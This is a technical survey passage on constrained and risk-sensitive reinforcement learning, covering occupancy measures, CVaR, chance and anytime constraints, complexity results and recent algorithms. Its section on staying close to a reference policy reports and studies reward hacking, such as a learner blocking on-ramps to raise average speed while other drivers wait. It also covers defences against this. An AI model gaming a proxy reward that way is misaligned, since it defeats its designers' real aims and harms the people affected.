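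The lemma is about objectives, but a similar difficulty arises when the curved function is a constraint. Suppose room 1 earns a reward of 1 per step and the other rooms earn nothing. The best safe policy is x = (0.449, 0.276, 0.276), where the slopes of g are 0.231, −0.115 and −0.115. With the correct multiplier, 2.89, the reward minus the multiplier times the slope is 0.33 in all three rooms, so staying in room 1 permanently scores the same as the best safe policy.

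Using the slopes as costs in a constraint with its own limit, instead of in a penalty, helps only partly. With a limit of 0.04, the constraint only caps the time spent in room 1 at 44.9%. A policy that splits the rest of its time badly, never visiting room 3, can still satisfy the constraint and earn just as much reward. The designer would also have to know the optimum already to write the constraint.

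### Averaging the policies

The standard way round the problem is to keep changing the temporary cost and to average the policies that result. To find a policy that satisfies g(x) ≤ 0, the learner repeats four steps:

1. Compute the average occupancy measure of all policies so far.
2. Take the gradient of g at that average and use it as the cost function.
3. Solve the ordinary reinforcement learning problem of minimising this cost.
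4. Add the new policy to the average.

Starting the patrol robot from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) gives:

| Round | Cheapest room | New average | g at the new average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | +0.027 |
| 1 | 3 | (0.25, 0.15, 0.60) | +0.092 |
| 2 | 2 | (0.17, 0.43, 0.40) | +0.022 |
| 3 | 1 | (0.375, 0.325, 0.30) | −0.017 |

The first round makes things worse because the new policy gets half the weight. By the third round the average is safe, although each added policy stays in a single room, where g is 0.65.

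Zahavy and colleagues describe the procedure as a game between a player that sets costs and a player that chooses policies. They show that many known methods for exploration, imitation and constrained problems are instances of it. If the gradients are bounded and each ordinary problem is solved exactly, the gap between g at the average and its minimum shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds. If the learner has to solve each problem from samples, their bounds on the number of samples needed for accuracy ε grow as 1/ε³ or 1/ε⁴, depending on how the costs are updated. For a non-convex g, the procedure still gives upper and lower bounds on the optimum, but they may not be equal.

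In the primal-dual version, which also accounts for reward, the learner maximises r minus λ times the gradient in each round and adjusts the multiplier λ as it would for a fixed cost. This version oscillates in the same way, and averaging again fixes the problem.

The average can be implemented in two ways. If the patrol robot draws one of the past policies at random at the start of each run, most runs spend all their time in one room, and the requirement holds only across many runs. If the robot instead follows a single memoryless policy recovered from the average, which here chooses a new room at random at every step, it covers all three rooms within a long run. Both methods have the same x, so a designer who needs coverage within each run has to constrain the time shares of individual runs. This requirement is stricter because g is convex, which makes its average over runs at least as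 large as its value at the average occupancy.

### Policy gradients and large state spaces

Solving a full reinforcement learning problem in every round takes a lot of computation. Policy-gradient methods instead take a small step from the current policy, recompute the temporary cost, and step again. The chain rule justifies this, because the gradient of g with respect to the policy's parameters equals the ordinary policy gradient for a reward function whose values are the slopes of g at the current x.

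The problem is not convex in the policy's action probabilities, though, so small steps could end at a poor local optimum. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues prove that this does not happen when there are finitely many states, the policy can take any form and the objective is concave in the occupancy measure x, because the one-to-one correspondence between policies and occupancy measures preserves enough of the convexity. The error falls as 1/t after t steps, and exponentially if the objective is strongly concave, as some objectives based on KL divergence are. Their method treats a constraint as a penalty in the objective, so the result does not guarantee that the final policy respects a hard limit.

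Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, argue that deep reinforcement learning loses little by moving to curved objectives. Once a neural network represents the policy, even an ordinary reward gives a non-convex problem. Popular algorithms already handle this by taking small steps based on the local slope, often with a limit on the KL divergence between successive policies, and they don't rely on the objective being linear in the occupancy measure. Milosevic and Scherf measure step size in the space of occupancy measures, where g is defined. They tested the resulting method on a 5 × 5 grid, where a pair of policies had to differ from each other as much as possible while staying within 0.1 bits of a reference (by Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL). It came close to the optimum, but this is one small example, and they leave convergence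 proofs to future work.

The larger practical obstacle is estimating x. A table of visit counts works for a hundred states but not for camera images. x is also harder to learn than a value function, because the flow equations relate a state to the states that lead into it, while Bellman's equation relates it to the states that follow, which a learner can sample by acting. Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this difficulty by fitting a probability distribution, represented for example by a neural network, directly to the states that the policy visits. Under their assumptions, the estimation error depends on the number of parameters in that distribution, not the number of states. They guarantee global optimality for concave objectives; for others, they prove only that the algorithm approaches a stationary point, where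 the objective's slope is close to zero.

Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, also deal with exploration, which most earlier theory assumes away. They assume that the transition probabilities are bilinear in known features, P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ M ψ(s′), where only the matrix M is unknown. If the learner collects fresh runs for every update, the number of runs needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε⁴, apart from logarithmic factors. Reusing old runs reduces this to 1/ε², but adds an error that depends on how well the chosen class of policies fits. The same rate holds for a more general model in which each next state has its own unknown coefficients.

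Several conditions limit what this result means for safety. The objective must be smooth, so entropy and KL divergence need a small constant inside the logarithm. Without it, the slope becomes infinite at any state-action pair the policy never visits. The objective can include limits on state occupancy only as penalties for violating them. The guarantee covers a policy drawn at random from all those the algorithm produced, but not the last one, which an engineer would normally deploy.

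*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a minimax method that trains a policy against the worst objective in a given set. The paper shows that constrained learning with fixed costs is a special case when some policy is strictly inside every limit. Choosing the worst-case objective then means choosing the Lagrange multipliers. The algorithm approaches a stationary point at a rate of 1/√K, but the theorem requires the objective to be strongly concave in the variable that selects the worst case. The Lagrangian is linear in its multipliers, so the rate does not apply to constrained problems unless an extra term makes the Lagrangian strongly concave in them.

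### Tightening the limit while the transitions are unknown

A learner that does not know the transition probabilities may mistake an unsafe policy for a safe one. Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal (2021), in *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Constraint Violations*, study the constraint g ≤ 0, where g is a convex function of several long-run average costs. To allow for the learner's error, they require g ≤ −ε instead and shrink ε as the learner gathers data.

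The algorithm works in epochs. Each epoch starts with an estimate of the transition probabilities and a margin of error that narrows with the number of visits to each state-action pair. The algorithm solves the tightened problem using the most favourable transition probabilities within that margin, then follows the resulting policy until the number of visits to some pair has doubled. At time t the tightening is ε = K√(ln t / t), where the designer sets the constant K. If ε shrinks too fast, violations accumulate, and if it shrinks too slowly, the learner gives up reward for no benefit.

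If some policy satisfies g ≤ −δ, then tightening the constraint to g ≤ −ε lowers the optimal reward by at most a constant multiple of ε/δ. To show this, we mix the optimal occupancy measure with that policy's, giving the latter a weight of ε/δ. By convexity, the mixture satisfies g ≤ −ε, and the reward it loses is at most proportional to that weight. For the patrol robot, tightening the limit by 0.005 reduces the best share of time in room 1 from 0.449 to 0.433.

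After T steps, with high probability, the shortfall in reward is of order 1/√T and the average constraint violation is of order 1/T. The "zero" in the title refers to the second rate, which means the total violation stays bounded however long the learner runs. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the learner can still break the constraint early on. They also apply g to the running average of the costs, so later caution can offset early harm, which suits a limit on average power consumption better than a limit on injuries.

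The result rests on two strong assumptions. The first is that every policy eventually reaches every state, which excludes processes with irreversible accidents. The second is that the slack δ is large. In its basic form, this condition is δ > L m S T_M √A, with m cost functions, S states, A actions, a mixing time of T_M steps, and L the most that g can change per unit of average cost. But costs lie between 0 and 1, so g cannot differ by more than L m between any two policies, and a slack that large would make every policy safe. The result is therefore informative only in its relaxed form, which multiplies the right-hand side by √(ln T / T) for a learner known to run for at least T steps. With 10 states, 4 actions, a mixing time of 20 and a slack of one tenth of L m, the relaxed condition requires T to be about 300 million.

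Agarwal and colleagues simulated a controller managing a single queue for 100,000 steps, over 100 separate runs. Larger values of K reduced both violations and reward, as expected. Updating the policy at every step earned more reward but broke the limits more often. Both limits were averages of fixed functions of the action, so the simulation did not test curved constraints. The ideal K depends on the mixing time, which a learner without a model would not know, and Agarwal and colleagues call this a major limitation.

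### Staying close to a reference to prevent reward hacking

All of these methods assume that the designer can write down what counts as harm. To limit a policy's distance from a reference policy, the designer only needs examples of acceptable behaviour. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use this kind of limit in *Correlated Proxies* against reward hacking, in which a learner scores highly on the reward it was given but does badly by the standard its designers had in mind. They object that ordinary constrained learning "simply shifts the difficulty" from specifying rewards to specifying constraints.

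One test case is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help to regulate the flow. The true aim is short commutes and the proxy reward is average speed, which go together when people drive normally. But a learner that maximises average speed learns to block the on-ramps with its cars, so that highway traffic moves freely while other drivers wait indefinitely. The proxy stops being reasonable once the learner's cars no longer drive normally.

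Their definition follows this diagnosis. A proxy is acceptable if its correlation with the true reward, over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits, is some q > 0. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference does. Let G_proxy and G_true be the policy's gains over the reference, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. Then

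G_true ≥ (1/q) × (G_proxy − √((1 − q²) χ²)),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of x from x_ref.

The bound follows from writing the standardised proxy as q times the true reward plus √(1 − q²) times an uncorrelated remainder. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, replacing x_ref by x changes the average of any standardised quantity by at most √χ². The remainder therefore contributes at most √((1 − q²) χ²) to the proxy's gain, and the rest must come from the true reward. With q = 0.8 and χ² = 0.25, the remainder contributes at most 0.3. A proxy gain of 0.4 then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.125, but a proxy gain of 0.3 or less does not guarantee any improvement.

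To use the bound, the learner maximises the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ². The resulting policy has the highest proxy reward among all policies no further from the reference in χ², so the penalty acts as a limit on χ², although the designer does not choose the limit in advance. The ratio x / x_ref comes from a discriminator, a neural network trained to distinguish the learner's state-action pairs from those of the reference.

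Comparing occupancy measures rather than action probabilities matters because small differences in action accumulate. A policy that departs from the reference with probability 1% at each step departs at least once in about 63% of hundred-step runs. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference at each step ended with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Training for language models usually penalises the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, which is easier to compute. But Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost none of the possible penalties on action probabilities can give a bound like theirs for runs of more than one step.

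Choosing χ² over KL matters for rare events. If the learner spends 1% of its time on a pair that takes up 0.001% of the reference's time, that pair adds about 0.07 to the KL divergence and about 10 to χ².

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in four simulated control tasks and one language-model task. For the control tasks, the table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Rewards for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

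| Task | Reference | Proxy only | Action penalty (KL) | Occupancy penalty (χ²) | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the learner hacked the proxy in every task. The occupancy penalty prevented this and closed about 85% of the gap between the reference and true-reward training in traffic and glucose, but only about 11% in the pandemic task. A version that compared visited states but not actions did better in the pandemic task but barely improved on the reference in traffic, so the choice of distance also matters. These are best-case figures, because the researchers chose each penalty strength using the true reward, which a designer facing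 this problem cannot see.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst true reward that has correlation q with the proxy. This gives a slightly different bound, G_true ≥ q G_proxy − √(1 − q²) √(χ² − G_proxy²), which raises the guaranteed gain in the example above from 0.125 to 0.14. More importantly, they found that the discriminator in the original implementation received too few updates to recognise unfamiliar behaviour, so the learner went on visiting state-action pairs that the reference never visits, even though the penalty for such pairs is infinite in theory. Training the discriminator more greatly reduced these visits. But they left runs containing such pairs out of their worst-case scores and reported the time spent there separately. They also know of no principled way to choose q. They searched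 for values instead, and chose ones from 0.3 in traffic to 0.9 in the glucose task.

### When the reference policy is unsafe

Staying close to a reference policy is safe only if the reference is safe. The guarantee of Laidlaw and colleagues can show that a policy does no worse than the reference, so the policy may still do badly if the reference does.

The Cauchy-Schwarz argument limits how much more often a new policy can cause harm than the reference does. Suppose the reference spends a share h of its discounted time causing some kind of harm. The indicator of this harm has standard deviation √(h(1 − h)) under the reference, so a policy within χ² of the reference has a share between h − √(h(1 − h) χ²) and h + √(h(1 − h) χ²). If h is 2% and χ² is at most 0.01, the new policy causes this harm at most 3.4% of the time. The argument applies to every kind of harm that is rare under the reference,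 including kinds that nobody thought to list, which no set of fixed-cost constraints can match.

If h is 20%, the same limit keeps the new policy's share at 16% or more, which stops the learner from becoming safe. In an extreme case, the reference is a driving policy that never brakes hard. Any policy that does brake hard spends time where the reference spends none, so its divergence is infinite. The limit therefore rules out hard braking, even when a child runs into the road.

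A designer can add a fixed-cost constraint on the known harm, and the combined problem is still convex, but the two limits must be compatible. Reducing the harm from 20% to 10% requires a χ² limit of at least 0.0625, and that looser limit also applies to every other kind of harm.

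## Constraints on the distribution of total cost

Suppose a robot can follow a steady policy, under which every run costs 1, or a volatile policy, under which a run costs 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Both have an expected cost of 1, so either both satisfy a limit on expected total cost or neither does. A designer who wants to rule out the run that costs 10 has to constrain the distribution of the total cost Z.

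### What each constraint limits

| Constraint | Condition | Quantity limited | Steady | Volatile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | Var(Z) ≤ v | variance of the total | 0 | 9 |
| Chance | Pr(Z > d) ≤ ε | probability of exceeding d (here 5) | 0 | 0.1 |
| CVaR | CVaR_ε(Z) ≤ d | average cost of the worst share ε of runs (here a tenth) | 1 | 10 |
| Almost-sure | Pr(Z ≤ d) = 1 | highest possible total | 1 | 10 |
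| Anytime | Pr(running total ≤ d after every step) = 1 | highest possible running total | 1 | 10 |

A variance limit does not restrict the level of cost, which is why the robot that always goes fast passed one earlier.

Whether a policy meets a chance constraint does not depend on how far its runs exceed the limit. With a permitted probability of 10%, the volatile policy would pass even if its bad runs cost 1,000. It also passes with a limit of 0.5, which the steady policy exceeds on every run. In finance, the smallest limit that a policy exceeds with probability at most ε is called its value at risk (VaR), so a chance constraint is equivalent to a limit on VaR. CVaR also takes into account how costly the worst runs are. It is never lower than VaR for the same ε, so a policy that meets a CVaR limit also meets the corresponding chance constraint.

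Almost-sure and anytime constraints differ only if costs can be negative. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) gives the example of a car that must not run out of fuel, where refuelling counts as a negative cost. Suppose the car has a 50-litre tank and needs 60 litres to reach a pump, where it would add 50, and then 30 more to finish its route. The net total of 40 litres is within the limit, but the car runs out of fuel before it reaches the pump. If costs are never negative, the running total never falls, so checking it at the end is enough.

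### Why the policy needs to remember its costs

In a two-step example adapted from McMahan and Zhu's proof, the first step has a cost of 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the robot does. At the second step, a bold action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, while a cautious action has no reward and no cost. The total cost may never exceed 1.

A robot that remembers the first cost can take the bold action exactly when that cost was 0, which earns an average reward of 0.5. A memoryless robot has to take the bold action with the same probability whatever the first cost was. Any probability above zero makes some runs cost 2, which the constraint forbids, so this robot must always be cautious and earns nothing. The gap between the two robots' rewards can be made arbitrarily large by raising the reward for the bold action.

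A limit on expected cost can't replace a constraint on the distribution of total cost. With a limit of 1, the robot can take the bold action half the time, and a quarter of its runs then cost 2. Tightening the limit to 0.5 prevents this, but only by ruling out the bold action altogether. A chance constraint doesn't discourage further costs once a run has gone over the limit, because that run already counts as a violation.

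Randomising can be necessary under a fixed-cost limit, but it does not help under an anytime constraint. If a random policy is certain to stay within budget, every action it might take is safe given what it does next, so the robot can pick the best one each time.

The multiplier also no longer measures how fast the best achievable reward changes with the budget. Suppose the only rewarding action has a cost equal to the whole budget. If the designer lowers the budget by any amount, the best achievable reward falls to zero. Because the reward jumps at this point, it has no rate of change there, and McMahan and Zhu conclude that linear programming and similar continuous methods fail.

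### Adding the remaining budget to the state

The robot does not need to remember its whole history. The cost so far is enough, or equivalently the budget left, which Wachi and colleagues write as η. Sauté RL, a 2022 method by Sootla and colleagues for almost-sure constraints, is built on this form of state augmentation. For costs that are never negative, the planning version works as follows:

1. Add η to the state and start it at the limit d.
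2. After a step with cost c, replace η by (η − c)/γ.
3. In each state, permit only actions whose cost is certain to be at most η.
4. Solve the result as an ordinary Markov decision process with no constraint.

The division by γ accounts for discounting, since the same budget covers more cost when the cost comes later. Without discounting, η is the limit minus the cost so far.

In the two-step example, η is either 1 or 0 when the robot reaches the second step. If η = 1, the robot may take the bold action, so the state is worth 1. If η = 0, it can take only the cautious action, and the state is worth 0. The average value is 0.5, and the policy is memoryless on the pairs (s, η).

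The check in step 3 covers only one step ahead, so a permitted action can still lead to a state where every action costs more than the remaining budget. McMahan and Zhu give these dead ends a value of minus infinity and plan backwards from the final step, so that the policy avoids any action that might lead to one. If every state has a zero-cost action, there are no dead ends.

Adding η to the state enlarges the table of states. With whole-number costs, no discounting and a budget of 100, η has 101 possible values, so the table is up to 101 times as large. A second budget of the same size raises the factor to 10,201. The growth can be much worse if each step's cost is an arbitrary decimal, because almost every sequence of choices then gives a different total. With two actions, the number of totals can double at every step, reaching 32,768 after 15 steps. McMahan and Zhu's exact method took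 about a minute on a 15-step problem.

Rounding each cost down to a multiple of a small unit reduces the number of possible totals. Since the recorded total is never higher than the true total, the method does not reject any policy that meets the budget, and the policy it finds earns at least as much reward as the best of these. Its true total may exceed the budget by at most one unit per step. With a permitted overrun of 10%, the method solved 100-step problems in about two seconds.

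These timings show only how long the bookkeeping takes when the limit never binds. Each step's cost was at most 1, and the budgets were 15 for 15 steps and 100 for up to 100 steps, so no policy could exceed its budget. In a separate comparison with budgets of 0.1 and 10, McMahan and Zhu ran a stricter version, which plans with a slightly smaller budget so that the true total stays within the original one. Its reward was close to that of the rounded method even in the worst of ten trials. This is encouraging, but the optimal reward can jump when the budget changes, so a slightly smaller budget can greatly reduce the reward in other problems.

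With a neural network, η adds one input rather than making a table longer. The network presumably still needs more experience, since it has to learn how to act in the same place with a nearly full budget and with a nearly empty one.

### The auxiliary variable for CVaR

A limit on CVaR requires the running total and one further number. The method rests on a formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev:

CVaR_ε(Z) = min over u of { u + (1/ε) E[max(0, Z − u)] }.

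The auxiliary variable u is a threshold, and the expectation is the average amount by which runs exceed it. Setting u to the VaR gives the minimum. For the steady policy with ε = 0.1, u = 1 gives 1 + 0 = 1. For the volatile policy, u = 0 gives 0 + 10 × 1 = 10, and no other u gives a lower value.

A policy therefore has a CVaR of at most d exactly when some u satisfies E[max(0, Z − u)] ≤ ε(d − u). For any one value of u, this is a limit on an expected total, which suggests the following procedure for costs that are never negative:

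1. Pick a threshold u between 0 and d.
2. Add the cost so far to the state.
3. Charge nothing until the running total passes u, and from then on charge only the part above u.
4. Maximise reward subject to a fixed-cost constraint on these charges, with limit ε(d − u).
5. Repeat for other values of u and keep the policy with the highest reward.

With d = 5, ε = 0.1 and u = 1, the limit on the average overshoot is 0.4. The steady policy never overshoots, so it meets the limit. The volatile policy overshoots by 9 in a tenth of its runs, so its average overshoot is 0.9 and it fails. It also fails for every other value of u.

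If totals are whole numbers from 0 to 100, the state space grows by a factor of at most 101. The best threshold u for any policy is one of the possible totals, so the designer has at most 101 thresholds to try. This means solving up to 101 linear programs, each on the enlarged state space.

The search over u is unavoidable in general because CVaR fails the linearity test even on the enlarged states. Suppose one policy always has a total cost of 5, and another has a total cost of 10 in 5% of runs and zero in the rest. Both average 5 over the worst tenth of runs. If the robot tosses a coin at the start to choose between them, the total cost is 10 in 2.5% of runs and 5 in half of them, so the worst tenth averages 6.25. The mixture therefore violates a limit of 5, which each policy satisfies on its own. The safe set is a union of polytopes, one for each u, and this union need not be convex.

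A chance constraint on the total cost is simpler. The designer can add the running total to the state and assign a cost of 1 at the last step if that total exceeds d, which gives a single constraint with a fixed cost function.

A variance limit v behaves more like CVaR. If the running total is y, a step with cost c raises the squared total from y² to (y + c)², an increase of c² + 2yc. These increases add up to Z², so E[Z²] is the expected total of a per-step cost that doesn't depend on the policy. But the variance also subtracts the squared mean, which is nonlinear in the occupancy measure. The designer can handle this by fixing the mean at some number m, which leaves two linear conditions, E[Z] = m and E[Z²] ≤ v + m², and then searching over m.

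### Turning a total limit into per-step limits

Wachi and colleagues use the remaining budget for another purpose. They want to show that a limit on the whole run is a special case of limits on single steps, which they consider easier to handle. Their lemma replaces C(π) ≤ d with the condition

E[cₕ] ≤ E[ηₕ] for every step h,

where cₕ is the cost at step h and ηₕ is the budget left when that step begins. For any given policy the replacement is correct, because the condition at step h is just a rearrangement of "the expected cost up to and including step h is at most d". If costs are never negative, the condition at the last step implies all the others.

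The difficulty is that ηₕ depends on what the policy did before step h. Suppose each of two steps can cost 0 or 1, the limit on the total is 1, and there is no discounting:

| Policy | Costs at steps 1 and 2 | Limits E[η] at steps 1 and 2 | Total | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Late | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Both | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 2 | No |

The limit at step 2 is 0 for the safe policy Early and 1 for the safe policy Late. If the designer fixes the limits at Late's values, the policy Both passes with twice the permitted cost. If the designer fixes them at Early's values, Late fails although it is safe. No other fixed pair of limits works, because any pair that accepts Early and Late must allow a cost of at least 1 at each step, so it also accepts Both.

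Under the survey's definition, one problem can be transformed into another only if both have the same set of safe policies. The survey's per-step problem also has a fixed limit for each step. By these definitions, the lemma does not hold, because its limits vary with the policy. It turns a fixed-cost constraint, the easiest kind, into a policy-dependent one, so a learner using it would have to recompute the limits whenever the policy changed.

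The survey's companion result for almost-sure constraints replaces Pr(Z ≤ d) = 1 with the requirement that cₕ ≤ ηₕ at every step with certainty. Because η is not averaged here, the limit can differ between runs of the same policy. In the bold-or-cautious example, it is 1 in half the runs and 0 in the rest. Again, no fixed limit works, but adding η to the state solves the problem completely, because the permitted actions then depend only on the enlarged state.

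### Counting unsafe steps in place of unsafe runs

A chance constraint may instead limit the probability of ever entering an unsafe state to ε. The survey bounds this probability by the expected number of unsafe steps, which a fixed-cost constraint can limit. The bound holds because every run that enters an unsafe state has at least one unsafe step.

The expected number of unsafe steps can be a very loose upper bound on the probability that a run enters an unsafe state. Suppose the designer allows a probability of at most ε = 1%, and a robot that enters an unsafe state typically stays there for 50 steps. Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps to 0.01 then allows only about 0.02% of runs to enter an unsafe state, which is fifty times stricter than the designer asked for.

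Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, bound the reward lost to this strictness. For runs of T + 1 steps, they write the stricter problem as a requirement on the average share of time spent in safe states. If λ is the optimal multiplier for that requirement, the loss is at most λεT/(T + 1), or about λε for long runs. The proof compares the stricter problem with a looser one that permits ε(T + 1) unsafe steps on average. Every policy that meets the chance constraint also meets this looser limit, and since both problems have fixed costs, the multiplier bounds the difference in their rewards.

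The same quantity bounds the duality gap of the chance-constrained problem, which need not be zero. The bound shrinks with ε only if λ does not grow too fast, and λ is large exactly when safety is hard to achieve. Where the loss matters, the designer can avoid the approximation by recording in the state whether an entry has already occurred, which doubles the number of states. Chen and colleagues instead derive a policy gradient for the probability itself, so that a learner can constrain it directly.

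### How hard the planning problems are

State augmentation reduces most problems with these constraints to familiar ones, but the augmented state space may be exponentially large. The complexity results show that this difficulty is at least partly inherent in the problems themselves.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that maximising expected reward under a variance limit is NP-hard in some settings and strongly NP-hard in others. Strongly NP-hard problems stay hard even when all the numbers involved are small. They also gave pseudo-polynomial algorithms, which run in manageable time when the rewards are small whole numbers but slow down as those numbers grow.

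McMahan and Zhu show that, for anytime constraints, the problem is NP-complete even with one state, two actions and no randomness. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the items with the highest total value that fit in a bag of limited capacity. At step i, the robot either leaves item i or takes it, receiving its value as reward and its weight as cost, so the best policy within the budget is the best way to pack the bag.

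With two budgets, even finding a policy that meets both is NP-hard. Consider the problem of dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums, which is itself NP-hard. Each budget is half the total, and at each step the robot counts the next number against one budget or the other. Any policy that stays within both budgets splits the numbers into groups with equal sums. So unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding a safe policy whenever one exists, even one with a low reward.

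Giving up a little precision in the constraint does help. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, allows the policy to exceed its limits by a tolerance τ and shows that a polynomial-time algorithm can then match the optimal reward, for problems with finitely many states and a fixed number of constraints. The policy's guarantees become:

| Constraint | Exact version | Approximate version |
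|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[Z] ≤ d | E[Z] ≤ d + τ |
| Almost-sure | Pr(Z ≤ d) = 1 | Pr(Z ≤ d + τ) = 1 |
| Chance | Pr(Z > d) ≤ ε | Pr(Z > d + τ) ≤ ε + τ |

McMahan describes this as the first polynomial-time result for chance constraints, which researchers had studied for over a decade. The theorem also covers combinations of different constraints, and deterministic policies under several expected-cost limits. It does not cover constraints on variance or CVaR.

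The running total is not always enough for this method, because an expected cost or a probability depends on all the ways a run might go, including those that did not happen. In such cases, the policy instead keeps track of an allowance, which limits the expected cost or probability of failure from that point on. At each step it chooses an action and an allowance for every possible next state, such that the average of these allowances, weighted by the probabilities of the states, does not exceed the current allowance. For example, suppose the robot is allowed a 1% probability of failure and the next state is equally likely to be a corridor or a crossing. The policy can allow 1% in each, or 2% at the crossing and none in the corridor. Choosing the best division is a knapsack problem, which McMahan solves approximately by rounding.

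For rare disasters, the tolerance on the probability matters more than the tolerance on the cost. If the intended violation rate ε is 0.1% and the tolerance τ on that probability is 1%, the guarantee permits violations in up to 1.1% of runs, eleven times the intended rate. The designer therefore needs τ to be well below ε, but the running time rises as τ shrinks.

### Learning from rare bad runs

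A planner that knows the transition probabilities can calculate the distribution of Z. A learner has to estimate it from a batch of runs, few of which have a high total cost. If the designer permits violations in 2% of runs, only about 20 runs in a batch of 1,000 contain information about the high-cost tail that the constraint limits. Two recent methods try to use the data more efficiently.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large observations. Its central theorem concerns the amount by which an observation exceeds a threshold, given that it does. For a high threshold and under mild conditions, this excess approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

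Pr(excess ≤ z) ≈ 1 − (1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ determines how heavy the tail is. With only two parameters to estimate, a small number of bad runs can be enough. The method, EVO, uses the expected cost as the threshold, fits the distribution to the costs above it, and requires the expected cost plus a high quantile of the fitted excess to stay within the limit. It also replays unusually costly and unusually rewarding experiences more often during training.

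Gao and colleagues tested EVO on eight simulated tasks, four in navigation and four in running under a speed limit, with a cost limit of 25, ten million training steps and six random seeds per method. The main baselines were:

- constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits expected cost and restricts how far each update can move the policy
- WCSAC, which limits CVaR on the assumption that costs follow a normal distribution
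- Sauté RL and a related method called Simmer, which both add the remaining budget to the state.

Each method's score is its average return divided by its rate of violations, normalised so that the five scores for a task add up to 1. EVO scored highest in seven of the eight tasks. Its lead was clear in three of the navigation tasks. In one of these, where a simple robot has to reach goals while avoiding hazards, EVO scored 0.275 and Sauté RL scored 0.192. In the other five tasks, the two methods were within 0.01 of each other, and Sauté RL scored slightly higher in one. Fitting the distribution took a few seconds in training runs of about twelve hours.

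The evidence that the method controls the tail is weaker than its name suggests. The researchers devised the score themselves, and it mixes reward with safety. The learning curves show average cost, which an expected-cost method also limits. The "zero-violation" theorem guarantees only that the expected cost stays within the limit after each update. The theory behind the Pareto fit applies to high thresholds, and the mean is not one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the fit can be poor when extreme costs are not much larger than normal ones. They also reuse old runs by multiplying each recorded cost by the ratio of the new policy's action probability to the old one's. This kind of correction is meant for estimating averages, and there is no general reason to expect it to reproduce the shape of a tail.

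Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid fitting the tail at all. Their method, Canary, uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability of a large value from the mean μ and variance σ² alone:

Pr(Z − μ ≥ t) ≤ σ² / (σ² + t²), for any t > 0.

Setting t = d − μ and requiring the right-hand side to be at most ε gives the constraint

(1/ε − 1) σ² ≤ (d − μ)², with μ ≤ d.

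For ε = 0.02, the factor on the left is 49, so the limit must be at least 7 standard deviations above the mean. If costs followed a normal distribution, about 2 would be enough. The margin is wide because the guarantee has to hold for every distribution. The volatile policy has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, so Canary would reject it for any limit below 22, even though its cost never exceeds 10.

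To estimate the variance, Canary adds the running total to the state and charges c² + 2yc at each step, with an adjustment for discounting. The constraint then becomes

(1/ε − 1) E[Z²] + 2d E[Z] ≤ (E[Z])²/ε + d².

On the enlarged states, the left-hand side is an expected total of fixed charges. The right-hand side contains the policy's own expected cost, and Tangri and Calliess call it a "policy-dependent bound". They recalculate it at each update and, as in CPO, limit the update's size to bound the resulting violation.

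The Cantelli constraint's advantage over CVaR is lower noise. The paper shows that, for a batch of N runs, the noise in a CVaR constraint relative to its signal grows in proportion to 1/(εN) as ε shrinks. For the Cantelli constraint, the corresponding rate is 1/(fN), where f is the share of runs with any cost at all. If the cost is battery use, every run has some cost, so f is 1 and a small ε does not increase the noise. If cost comes only from rare collisions, f is also small and the advantage disappears.

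The experiments tested Canary with ε = 0.02 and 30 random seeds on three tasks: a four-legged robot with a limited battery, a robot that navigates around hazards, and a 4 × 4 grid with icy squares. The baselines were PPO, a standard algorithm without constraints; CPO with a direct estimate of the violation probability; and CPPO and CVaR-CPO, which both limit CVaR. The table gives the average percentage of runs over the limit in the second half of training and, in brackets, the percentage of seeds that kept this rate to 2% or less.

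| Method | Battery | Hazards | Ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2 (100) | 1.1 (87) | 1.6 (87) |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8 (0) | 1.5 (87) | 2.0 (53) |
| CPPO | 4.8 (3) | 4.5 (47) | 35.4 (0) |
| CPO | 3.0 (0) | 6.0 (0) | 4.1 (7) |
| PPO | 69.4 (0) | 51.2 (0) | 30.8 (0) |

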